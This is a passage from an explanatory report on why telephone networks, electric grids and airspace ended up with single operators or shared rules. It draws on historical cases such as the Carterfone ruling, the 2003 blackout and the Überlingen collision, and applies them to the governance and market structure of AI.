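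Other states also tried ordering rival telephone companies to connect their networks. California's supreme court rejected a connection order as "confiscatory" in 1913, while Wisconsin's upheld one in 1916. Connecting rival networks was technically possible, but it did not guarantee lasting competition. In one city, customers gradually left the Bell exchange until it closed. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the two exchanges kept their customers for a time but eventually merged.

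Safety played little part in this debate, and when it did come up, it was as an argument for competition. Some independent telephone companies said that a business with two separate telephone lines was safer because it could still make calls if one failed.

### "Harm to the network"

AT&T put more weight on the technical dangers later, when it was defending its monopoly. Its tariff, the published document of its prices and terms, forbade customers to attach any device the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T said outside equipment could damage the network, injure repair workers and spoil other customers' service.

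The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. In 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T because the device made voices fainter and less clear at the other end. At worst, this spoiled the conversation for the two people on the line. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956. It pointed out that a speaker could get much the same result with a cupped hand, and said customers were entitled to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

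AT&T argued that to be responsible for the telephone system, it needed complete control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. The FCC disagreed in 1968, in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked telephone calls to two-way radios. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, designed it for people such as oilfield workers, who had radios but no telephone nearby. When someone called, an operator placed an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device passed the voices between the telephone and the radio without a wired connection to the telephone line. The FCC found that the Carterfone did no harm and struck down the tariff because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones. Telephone companies could still bar equipment that caused damage, and they could propose technical standards.

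AT&T then let customers connect their own equipment, but usually only through a protective device that they had to rent from the telephone company. The hazards AT&T described were real, and a National Academy of Sciences panel examined them in 1970. A faulty machine could put a dangerous voltage on the line and electrocute a repair worker. If its signal was too strong, or the line's two wires were badly balanced, the signal could leak into neighboring wires and disturb other people's calls. Incorrect control signals could confuse the switching equipment. The panel concluded that either protective devices or technical standards backed by enforced certification could prevent these harms.

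There was little evidence that outside equipment had caused such harm. By the time the FCC adopted new rules in 1975, the telephone companies had not shown any significant damage. The good record of equipment behind protective devices proves little, since the devices may have prevented the damage. The independent telephone companies are better evidence, because for decades they had connected exchanges full of other manufacturers' equipment to the Bell network. But they had trained staff to maintain it, which an ordinary household lacked.

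The new rules, known as Part 68, took full effect in 1977. A manufacturer had to show that its equipment stayed within set limits on voltage, signal strength and line balance, even after rough handling and simulated lightning surges. If the equipment passed, the manufacturer registered it with the FCC, and customers could plug it into a standard jack without a protective device. The telephone company could disconnect anything that caused harm, which meant electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faulty billing, or worse service for people other than those on the call. This definition left customers free to buy a telephone with poor sound quality.

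Part 68 was an interface standard. It addressed hazards at the point where privately owned equipment connected to the network, so AT&T no longer needed to own the telephone to protect the line. Common ownership was only one way to meet the real need for compatibility. Rule-making remained centralized while millions of customers came to own their equipment. In 2000 the FCC decided to transfer responsibility for writing even the technical limits to private standards bodies.

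This solution worked partly because engineers could list the main hazards and measure them in a laboratory before a product went on sale. Regulators could easily copy it for an AI system that sends a few simple commands to a machine. Certifying a general-purpose model this way would be much harder, because nobody can list in advance everything it might send.

### Long distance and the breakup

American Heritage, a history magazine, credits competition in long-distance calls mostly to microwave radio, which let a rival compete without duplicating AT&T's enormous landline system. In 1969 the FCC allowed a small company, MCI, to offer private microwave lines between Chicago and St. Louis. A 1977 court ruling made it possible for MCI to sell ordinary long-distance calls to the public. But MCI still needed Bell's local wires to reach most of its customers.

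The Justice Department had sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of using its local monopolies to hold back competitors in long distance and equipment. AT&T's managers had spent decades defending the benefits of integration. According to the Telecommunications History Group, the two sides announced a settlement on January 8, 1982, under which AT&T would give up its local exchange operations. This structural separation took effect on January 1, 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks, while AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their wires, and at first they could not sell most long-distance service.

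The settlement treated local service as a monopoly and long distance as a competitive market. The cost evidence for that division was weak. Mueller cites a 1979 review of the research that found savings from size most clearly in long-distance transmission and least clearly in local exchanges. Peter Huber, a critic of the settlement, thought it had reversed the two markets, and argued that long-distance competition had failed while the local monopoly was finished. He was too pessimistic about long distance, where AT&T's share of revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. His view of local service held up better, since mobile and cable companies later took many of the local companies' customers. McNish, however, concludes from the wider deregulation of the 1990s that some assets stay uncompetitive despite every attempt to change that.

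Ownership became more concentrated again as the regional companies merged. By the end of 2006, a company that used the AT&T name owned four of the original seven. These mergers resulted more from markets and antitrust policy than from any new evidence that separate owners made the network unsafe. A single owner had not guaranteed reliability either, since AT&T's long-distance network failed in January 1990.

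The Defense Department had opposed the breakup because it wanted one company to manage the network in a national emergency. The settlement therefore required the regional companies to provide a single point of contact for emergencies. The seven companies gave the job to Bellcore, a research and engineering company they owned jointly.

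## Why does the electric grid have one operator but many owners?

The physical case for a single operator is stronger for electricity than for the telephone. Poor coordination between two telephone companies prevents some callers from reaching each other, while poor coordination between two connected power companies can cause blackouts at both and at companies hundreds of miles away. Yet the North American system had nearly 3,500 utility organizations in the early 2000s, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). About 140 control centers balanced supply and demand, each in its own area. "One operator" therefore means one per area, and the areas range from a single company's territory to several states.

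### How a fault spreads

The power entering the wires must match the power leaving them at every instant, even though batteries can now store some electricity for later. North American generators produce alternating current at 60 cycles per second. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Large swings can damage turbines, so automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers before the frequency falls too far. To avoid these outages, operators forecast demand, schedule power stations to meet it, and keep adjusting the stations' output.

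Operators also can't normally choose which line the power takes. It divides among all the paths, and more of it flows where the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) is lower. Suppose a power station sells 300 megawatts to a city and delivers it over two lines, one with twice the impedance of the other. The line with lower impedance carries 200 megawatts and the other carries 100. If the first line fails, all 300 megawatts shift to the second almost instantly, even if it belongs to a company that had no part in the sale. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags. If it sags into a tree, automatic switches disconnect it, and its load shifts to the remaining lines.

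To prevent such a chain, operators must run the grid so that it can lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. For example, a city might be supplied by three identical lines, each able to carry 400 megawatts in an emergency. Together they could carry 1,200, but losing one would then leave the other two with 600 each. The N-1 criterion therefore limits the lines' total load to 800, so that if one fails, the other two carry 400 each. Another failure would then overload the last line, so the operator has at most 30 minutes to reduce the total to 400 by starting power stations inside the city or, as a last resort, cutting off customers.

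This precaution leaves expensive equipment partly idle, and much of the benefit goes to neighboring operators, as with airline baggage screening. It also requires operators to know what is happening on lines outside their territory. Both are good reasons for common rules and shared data, though not necessarily for a common owner.

Engineers can also loosen the coupling between grids. North America has three main grids, one in the east, one in the west and one in Texas, joined only by a few direct-current links that disturbances do not easily cross. Québec has similar links with its neighbors, and it kept its power during the 2003 blackout, except in a small area wired directly to Ontario. But neighbors connected this way cannot instantly make up the shortfall when a power station fails.

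### Monopoly before the grid

In 1898, Samuel Insull called for state regulation and exclusive territories in a speech to the electric companies' trade association. There was no large grid to coordinate then. Most companies served a single city, where several might compete under franchises from the city council. Insull argued that one company could supply an area at lower cost than several. A power company needs enough equipment for its busiest hour, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. If factories need 100 kilowatts by day and homes need 100 in the evening, two companies serving them separately need 200 kilowatts of generators, while one company serving both needs only 100. Insull also expected investors to lend at lower interest rates to a company with no rivals.

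Wisconsin and New York created the first powerful state commissions in 1907. According to a history published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Wisconsin law, which other states copied, let the commission set prices, control the building of new capacity, and approve the sale of shares and bonds. The commission could also keep out competitors by refusing them a "certificate of public convenience and necessity".

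State commissions had less success with holding companies, which owned controlling shares in other companies. Insull and others stacked these in layers, so a fairly small investment at the top controlled utilities in many states. A commission could inspect the local utility's accounts, but it had little power over a distant parent that charged the utility high fees for engineering and management. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity business. Insull's group collapsed that year. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 then forced many groups to break up, generally leaving each with a single connected system.

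These events do not fit the argument that safety concerns lead to monopoly. Regulated monopolies came first, for reasons of cost and finance, and companies later connected them into large grids. As those connections grew, Congress made ownership less concentrated.

### Whom did the commissions serve?

Economists long assumed that state commissions kept electricity prices well below what an unregulated monopoly would charge. George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this in 1962, as the economist Sam Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993). They compared prices in the early 1920s across the states, about a third of which had not begun regulating before 1920, and adjusted for income, urbanization, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. The remaining price difference between regulated and unregulated states was under 5 percent and statistically weak, which suggested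 that regulation had achieved very little.

The study made economists much more skeptical of regulation, but its main estimate was wrong. Stigler and Friedland had given regulated states the wrong numerical code and used the wrong kind of logarithm. Peltzman reports that when he and others corrected both mistakes in the original data, regulation appeared to have lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The corrected estimate was still statistically weak, so the data can't rule out that regulation had no effect, but they give even less support to the confident view that it failed.

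In *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1978), Gregg Jarrell tested whether states created commissions to restrain monopolies. If they had, the first states to create them should have had the highest prices. He found that these states had lower prices and profits than the others before regulation, and that their prices and profits rose relative to the others' afterward. He concluded that the companies had wanted protection from competition. This fits Insull's campaign and Stigler's 1971 theory that a few companies with a great deal at stake can organize to influence a regulator, while each of their many customers has too little at stake to bother. Economists call the result regulatory capture.

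Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, reached a similar conclusion using data on prices over time. Their model allowed prices to influence regulators as well as regulators to influence prices. The results suggested that regulators responded more to the companies' concerns and tended to step in when prices, and therefore profits, were falling.

Price wars might also explain Jarrell's result, since prices could have risen after a price war even without a commission. The economic historian John Neufeld argued in 2008 that companies also had a legitimate reason to want state regulation. A power company can't move its wires, so once it had built them, a city council could force its prices down or demand bribes. A state commission might protect it from this, and customers could gain too if investors then built more. The Knowledge Problem blog post *Continuing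 Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* reports evidence against that hope. Capture apparently harmed investment more than any protection from state regulation helped it.

All these studies are about prices, profits and investment. They can't show whether regulated monopolies had fewer blackouts than competing companies would have had.

### Shared rules and independent operators

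On November 9, 1965, a protective relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power from a generating plant in Ontario toward Toronto. The load had passed a limit the operators did not know about, which triggered the relay. The power shifted to the other four lines, and all of them disconnected within 2.5 seconds. The resulting surges blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario, affecting 30 million people, some for 13 hours.

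The industry responded in 1968 by founding what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). NERC centralized rule-making by writing standards for operating and planning the grid, but it did not own or operate the grid and could not punish anyone for ignoring the standards. NERC relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest" of its members, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

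At the time, most customers still bought electricity from a company that owned the power stations and lines and ran the control room. In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the companies it regulated to open their long-distance lines to competing generators, on the same terms they gave themselves. But a company that both ran the lines and sold power could still favor its own power stations, for example by declaring a line full when a competitor wanted to use it.

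One answer was the independent system operator, which balances supply and demand across its region and runs the wholesale market. It directs the use of its members' transmission lines but owns none itself. FERC encouraged these operators but did not require them, and in much of the Southeast, vertically integrated utilities still run their own systems.

In regions that have a grid coordinator, a single organization has a monopoly on coordination but has not taken over the rest of the industry. This arrangement makes it easier for generating companies to compete with each other. Under McNish's test for natural monopoly, a service should come under utility regulation only if it can be separated in this way from the parts of the business where competition works.

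### August 14, 2003

The worst blackout in North American history began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy owned the lines and ran the control room. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was supposed to monitor 37 control areas from Manitoba to Kentucky, including FirstEnergy's. American Electric Power (AEP), FirstEnergy's neighbor to the south, had a different regional coordinator, PJM.

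Shortly after noon, MISO's program for estimating the condition of the grid began giving poor results because its data did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected the problem, forgot to turn the automatic updates back on, and went to lunch. When his colleagues noticed, a second line failure that was missing from the data caused more trouble. MISO went without reliable early warnings for almost four hours.

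At 1:31 p.m. a large generator near Lake Erie shut down, and FirstEnergy had to import more power to the Cleveland area. It did not check whether the system could survive another failure.

At about 2:14 FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Nothing alerted the operators, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. People relying on an AI tool could make the same mistake. The main computer running the software failed at 2:41. A backup computer took over with the program still stalled, and it failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

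Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines short-circuited against trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The first was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. AEP had called FirstEnergy at 2:32 to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected, but the operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Staff at a nuclear plant also called repeatedly about voltage swings. At 3:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the technicians, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

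Smaller lines were already failing. Just before 4:06, a relay registered a heavy overload on another major line as a short circuit and disconnected the line. After that, people could no longer stop the collapse. Power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, and automatic equipment shut down lines and power stations to protect them from damage. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had stopped. About 50 million people lost power, some of them for four days.

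The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 would have prevented the wider blackout. That was about a fortieth of the demand that eventually lost power. FirstEnergy had the authority to cut off that demand but didn't understand its situation. MISO had no signed agreement giving it that authority over FirstEnergy, although the Task Force thought MISO should have given orders anyway. AEP and PJM saw one of the overloads and started arranging to cancel power sales across the region, which would barely have helped.

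The confusion over who could give orders in Ohio is evidence for stronger regional operators. In the Northeast, the regional bodies had more authority over their members and fewer boundaries to coordinate across. But MISO's software failure shows that a central operator can also lose track of the system's condition, and New York's single operator could not keep the cascade out of its territory. The trouble started with FirstEnergy, which owned the lines, ran them, and was responsible for trimming the trees, so a split between ownership and operation did not cause it.

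### From voluntary rules to law

NERC identified seven violations of its rules by FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM, but it could not fine any of them. It had no rule on trimming trees. Regional councils funded NERC, and their members were the companies it was supposed to oversee. The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with penalties.

Congress provided for mandatory grid reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC chose NERC as the national reliability organization the following year, and the standards became enforceable in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC, a self-regulatory organization, develops the standards with the industry, and FERC approves them or sends them back.

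The same law that centralized the enforcement of safety rules also repealed the Holding Company Act of 1935, which had limited concentrated ownership, though neither change required the other. NERC had already listed sixteen functions, such as balancing supply and demand, that someone has to perform on any grid. It held that almost any arrangement of companies could be reliable if a responsible body performed each function and followed the rules, though some arrangements would be harder or more expensive to run. The Task Force also warned regulators that companies might use reliability as a "smokescreen" for keeping out competitors. AT&T's long fight against harmless telephone attachments suggests the warning was sensible.

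In regions with independent operators, different bodies now hold the five kinds of control. The regional operator balances the grid, many companies own the equipment, and NERC and FERC set the reliability rules. State commissions enforce duties to local customers, and the U.S. Department of Energy can order power stations to run in an emergency.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

Control of the grid is more concentrated in Spain, where one company, Red Eléctrica, operates the national system and owns the high-voltage lines. Mainland Spain and Portugal still had a total blackout on April 28, 2025. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the cascade took about 90 seconds, and that calculations that morning had shown the system to be N-1 secure, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single component.

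An expert panel set out the causes of the blackout in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, many factors combined, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and power stations that cut their output quickly or disconnected. Voltage rose fast, and more and more generators disconnected. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe.

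Voltage is harder to manage from a distance than frequency. The frequency is the same throughout a connected grid, so a power station in Poland can help steady it in Spain. Controlling voltage depends on reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in the equipment. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so power stations near the problem have to supply or absorb it.

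EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, found that most Spanish renewable plants were not set up to respond to changes in local voltage. They kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Spanish rules had required plants to be capable of controlling voltage for years, but nobody had used that capability. Red Eléctrica was due to begin using it in the last quarter of 2025, several months after the April blackout.

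The operator put some of the responsibility on the generators. Red Eléctrica (2025) called its daily calculations appropriate and said it had assumed in them that every generator met its legal obligations. It denied wrongdoing again after the panel's final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel blamed nobody, but that doesn't settle who was at fault. Although its leaders came from operators in unaffected countries, its members included a Red Eléctrica expert and national regulators.

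The panel recommended better monitoring, closer coordination, and more data exchange between the companies involved. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the panel also wanted a common range of permitted voltages, since the limits in Spain and Portugal differ. Red Eléctrica's main recommendation was a voltage-control service covering every type of generation. This would give the operator more real-time influence over power stations without changing who owns them.

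## Why is each piece of airspace controlled by one organization?

Air traffic controllers have more direct control than grid operators, because they can tell each pilot which way to turn and how high to fly. Their main job is to keep aircraft apart, usually by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height. Two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each would close a 5-mile gap in 20 seconds, so controllers try to resolve conflicts several minutes ahead.

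### One controller at a time

*Annex 11* (2018), a set of air traffic rules from the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), allows only one control unit at a time to direct a flight. One unit is also responsible for all the aircraft in a given block of airspace, though it may delegate responsibility for some of them to another unit if the two coordinate.

Suppose two companies competed to control flights in the same airspace, each directing its own airline customers. Two aircraft, one from each company's customers, are approaching each other at 35,000 feet. Both controllers notice, and each tells their own aircraft to descend to 34,000. Either instruction alone would have prevented a collision, but together they put the aircraft back on a collision course 1,000 feet lower. The controllers could telephone each other to agree on which aircraft should move, but that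 takes time. If they disagree, someone needs the final say, and whoever has it is in effect the single controller.

Contradictory orders contributed to a collision between a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on July 1, 2002. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists 71 dead. The orders came from a controller in Zurich and from collision-avoidance devices on board the planes. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they began to do so within seven seconds. Their device then issued an order to climb, but they kept descending, perhaps because the controller repeated his instruction. The 757's crew was also descending, as its device had ordered.

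Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe had seen the two aircraft converging. They tried to telephone Zurich but couldn't get through, and they had no authority to direct the flights themselves. Giving one unit sole control prevents conflicting orders, but it can also leave a neighboring unit that notices a mistake unable to correct it.

The remedy was a clear rule that crews should obey the device. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol held that the device's advice comes before everything except dangers such as hitting the ground. The devices on two aircraft exchange radio signals so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and they need no equipment on the ground. In the last seconds before a collision, authority therefore passes from the central controller to two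 machines that follow a common standard. This complicates Perrow's case for central authority in tightly coupled systems, because in the air such authority works well with a few minutes to spare but is too slow when there is no slack.

### How controllers divide the sky

The world's airspace is divided among many controllers, with one for each block. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has 21 centers for flights between airports, according to its accident history *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. A pilot crossing the country talks to one center after another, and each center divides its own airspace into smaller sectors. Under the ICAO rules, a unit cannot hand over an aircraft until the next unit accepts it. If the next unit is too busy, the aircraft can circle until there is room.

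Controllers divide the sky largely because one person can watch only so many aircraft. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs that might come into conflict (12 × 11 ÷ 2), while two sectors with six aircraft each have only 15 pairs per sector. But every boundary adds work and some danger. Pilots usually switch to the next controller's radio frequency a few minutes before that controller becomes responsible for the flight. SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* warns that during those minutes, the first controller is still responsible for the flight but can't instruct it. *ATC Unit Coordination* adds that a controller who discovers an unannounced flight may have to replace a whole traffic plan quickly.

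Computers could reduce the need for small sectors. About 7,000 aircraft are over the United States at any time, which makes about 24.5 million pairs. A computer could watch all of them, which no person could do. If software took over this work, the remaining reasons to divide the sky would be to limit the damage from any one failure and to respect national sovereignty.

ICAO recommends drawing airspace boundaries to suit air routes and efficient service rather than national borders. A country can also let another country control traffic over its territory without giving up sovereignty, and either country can end the arrangement at any time. Under such an arrangement, a controller in Zurich could be directing aircraft over Germany.

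### The airlines' own control center

Airlines started the first U.S. center for controlling flights between airports. In the mid-1930s, Newark and Chicago handled 50 to 60 takeoffs and landings an hour at peak times, according to Kraus's *Celebrating 75 Years of Federal Air Traffic Control*. Airport controllers cleared pilots to land, but pilots waiting their turn had to avoid each other themselves, even in bad weather. In September 1935, the government approved the first of several safety agreements among airlines that shared busy routes, but these agreements did not bind other pilots. In November, the federal Bureau of Air Commerce temporarily banned flying by instruments near the main routes. Two weeks later, it relaxed the ban for scheduled airlines and aircraft with suitable radios.

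The Bureau wanted to control these routes itself but lacked the money. Its director, Eugene Vidal, persuaded the airlines to begin, promising that the Bureau would take over in 90 to 120 days. American, Eastern, TWA and United opened the Newark center on December 1, 1935, according to *We Guide You Home* (2017), a history from the controllers' union, NATCA. Early controllers had no direct radio link to pilots, so they telephoned instructions to the airlines' dispatchers, who passed them on. They tracked flights by moving small markers across a map every 15 minutes.

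The government took over the centers on July 6, 1936, about three months late. By then the airlines had opened centers in Chicago and Cleveland too. The airline-run centers had kept only airline flights apart. The Bureau decided it had to control everyone flying by instruments, because a private plane in the same cloud could be as dangerous to an airliner as another airliner. From August, civil pilots who wanted to fly by instruments on these routes needed a special qualification, a two-way radio and a flight plan. Few private pilots could meet these requirements, so the rules largely kept them away.

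The airlines had coordinated with each other, but they couldn't make other pilots follow their rules. Although an airline can refuse a competitor's unscreened bags, it can't keep a private plane out of the sky. This was a good reason to give the controller legal authority over everyone. A government could have done that without running the centers itself.

### The Grand Canyon collision

Twenty years later, controllers still had no responsibility for much of the American sky. On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 left Los Angeles three minutes apart on routes that would cross near the Grand Canyon. TWA's crew asked to climb from 19,000 feet to 21,000, but a controller refused because the United flight would be at that height. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds. The controller agreed and told them about the United flight, but under this clearance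 the pilots themselves had to see and avoid other aircraft. Staying above the clouds took the TWA flight to 21,000 feet anyway.

By about 10:13, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports that put both aircraft at 21,000 feet and due at the same line on the map at 10:31. They were in uncontrolled airspace, so he had no duty to warn them, and he didn't. They collided at about 10:31, killing all 128 people on board. The rules left the pilots to avoid each other by sight, and although nobody had given them conflicting orders, they probably could not see each other in time.

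Elsewhere, duplication was a problem because military and civilian aircraft used separate control systems. The two sides also favored different navigation equipment, and airlines put off buying any until the government chose between them. In 1957 Congress acted on a report, described by the Eno Center for Transportation, and created a board to mediate between the Commerce and Defense departments. Two more collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. In his *Special Message to the Congress* that June, Eisenhower (1958) asked for a single organization to manage what civil and military aviation had in common. The Federal Aviation Act, signed in August, gave the new Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA, sole responsibility for developing a common system. Mediation had lasted only a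 year, so its replacement doesn't prove that two coordinated systems could never have worked.

A single controller can still rely too much on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller was handling both aircraft but had let the helicopter's crew take responsibility for staying clear of the jet by sight.

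### One controller, many airlines

For forty years the U.S. government also controlled the airline business. A 1938 law let a federal authority regulate fares and decide which airlines could fly which routes. From 1940, according to the FAA, the Civil Aeronautics Board did this work, while a different agency ran traffic control. The Board admitted no new major long-distance airlines before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. Afterward, hundreds of would-be airlines applied to the FAA for safety certificates. The Board lost its powers over fares and routes and closed in 1985.

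Traffic control stayed with one agency throughout, and the rate of fatal airline accidents kept falling. This is strong evidence that an industry can need a single coordinator without needing to be a monopoly. Airlines do dangerous work in a crowded space and need a common controller, yet they can compete on fares and routes. Mergers later left four airlines with about four-fifths of domestic traffic, but they merged for commercial reasons, not because traffic control required it.

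When about 12,300 U.S. air traffic controllers went on strike on August 3, 1981, airlines could not switch to another provider. The strike grounded about 35 percent of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights. President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, and the FAA then fired about 11,400 of them. Supervisors and military controllers helped keep the remaining flights moving.

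### Who should own the controller?

Several countries have moved air traffic control out of government departments without introducing competition. In 1996 Canada sold its system for C$1.5 billion to Nav Canada, a non-profit company with no shareholders. Airlines, private aviation, unions and the government choose most of its directors. In 2001 Britain sold 46 percent of National Air Traffic Services (NATS) to a group of airlines, gave 5 percent to the staff and kept 49 percent.

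| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | FAA | Nav Canada | NATS |
| **Main source of money** | Aviation taxes and federal budgets | Charges to aircraft operators | Charges to aircraft operators |
| **Check on charges** | Congress sets the taxes | Operators can appeal to a federal agency | Civil Aviation Authority caps en route charges |
| **Safety regulator** | Also the FAA | Transport Canada | Civil Aviation Authority |

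In 2017 Representative Bill Shuster proposed moving American air traffic control to a non-profit company. President Donald Trump and the controllers' union supported him. Private and business flyers feared that airlines would dominate the company and make them pay more. The bill never reached a vote in the full House, and Shuster gave up on it in early 2018.

The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied commercialized providers in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and New Zealand in 2005. It found that safety had stayed the same or improved, and that the providers had taken steps to control costs and invested in new technology. But the study mostly compared each country before and after commercialization, at a time when technology was improving everywhere, and serious accidents are too rare to show small differences in safety. The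 Congressional Research Service concluded in 2017 that no model had proved clearly better or worse than the others, or than the FAA, in productivity, cost, service or safety.

Providers funded by charges lose income when people fly less. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, NATS needed £130 million from the government and the airport company BAA. Nav Canada raised its charges by nearly 30 percent in 2020, during the pandemic. Private investment also did not prevent breakdowns, such as the failure of NATS's flight-planning system in August 2023.

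Europe has more than thirty national providers, and joint studies by the FAA and Eurocontrol have found that the United States handles more flights with fewer controllers. Splitting a continent among so many organizations probably raises costs. But Europe's skies are also very safe, so the case for a single continent-wide provider depends more on cost than on safety.

Only one organization controls the traffic at a time, but it can be replaced, and companies can compete for the contract. Gatwick Airport, near London, moved its control tower contract from NATS to a German-owned competitor in 2016 and back in 2022. In the United States, private contractors run more than 250 smaller towers under FAA rules.

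### The American system in 2026

The FAA's record reflects poorly on the single public provider model. The agency has been trying to replace its equipment since the early 1980s, when it published a 20-year plan for a state-of-the-art system. It later scaled back the most ambitious automation after development problems. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), the FAA considered 51 of its 138 systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable.

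The FAA was also short about 3,000 controllers in 2025. On April 28, controllers in Philadelphia who direct flights around Newark lost radar and radio contact for up to 90 seconds. The FAA had moved their work from New York in 2024, partly because of a staff shortage there, but their radar data still came from New York over telecommunications lines. Radar failed again on May 9. Several controllers took trauma leave after the April failure, which left even fewer people on duty, and airlines canceled hundreds of flights.

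Congress provided $12.5 billion for a replacement program in July 2025. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fiber-optic cable. It plans to finish the first phase, which covers equipment such as radios and radar, by December 2028. The second phase would replace the automation that tracks aircraft. The FAA expects it to cost about $10.2 billion, excluding buildings, and has set no start or end date. GAO also found 11,389 project schedules with no master schedule connecting them, so different crews may disrupt the same control room one after another.

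Other signs were mixed at best. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reports that the radar replacement had slipped to September 2028, with 1.6 percent of installations complete. Ryan's *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor* (2026) reports that officials were considering a smaller role for Peraton, eight months after giving it a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the new systems. On November 13, 2026, a telecommunications failure halted departures nationwide, though aircraft on the ground could wait safely. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Air-Traffic Outage Exposes Risks in FAA Modernization* (2026), the FAA said its old equipment had become unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

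These problems don't show that two controllers in one sector would do better. Canada and Britain also have single providers, whose managers can plan investment without waiting for a legislature to approve each budget. But dissatisfied airlines can't leave any of these providers, so pressure to improve has to come from regulators, owners or voters.

The FAA is adding AI mainly to traffic planning. In June 2026 it gave Air Space Intelligence a contract for software to support its national command center, which plans traffic across the country. The agency calls the system the center's "new technological backbone" (Graham, 2026, *FAA awards software and AI contract*). The SMART platform combines 200 streams of data to recommend changes to flight schedules and the use of airspace (FAA, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*). *Aviation regulators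 turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) puts the cost of the wider push for efficiency at $875 million and reports that critics think it won't solve the bigger problems.

By early October the FAA was introducing an AI tool at Washington-area airports. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been skeptical, said talking with the FAA's head had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised that AI will be introduced gradually and under human oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). If people do keep control, there should be more time to correct a bad recommendation from the software than a bad instruction to a pilot. But a bad recommendation could also affect far more flights, because the software works at the most centralized level of the system.

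### Which other networks are like this?

Each piece of airspace needs a single controller because aircraft need the same space, can't stop in midair, and may crash if two people give them conflicting orders. Busy railway junctions are similar, although trains can stop. The power grid also needs someone to balance each area, but the boundaries between areas protect it less well because a surge of electricity crosses into a neighbor's lines without having to be accepted first, as an aircraft can be.

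The argument applies poorly to most uses of AI. Two hospitals can use different models to read X-rays without interfering with each other. Driverless cars from competing companies share the road, but they can usually slow down or stop, and they can follow common traffic rules. Drones are a harder case, but several companies already share low-altitude airspace by exchanging flight plans. Where two AI programs could give conflicting commands to the same machine, such as the gates of a dam, one program must be able to overrule the other. That authority can be limited to the dam, and the companies that supply the programs can still compete.

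## Is AI itself a natural monopoly?

Some legal scholars and economists doubt that the market has room for competing suppliers of AI programs. They think one company might be able to make frontier models for everyone at a lower total cost than several could. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of accidents or conflicting commands.

### The cost test

Economists define a natural monopoly by comparing costs. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, one firm is cheapest when

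C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

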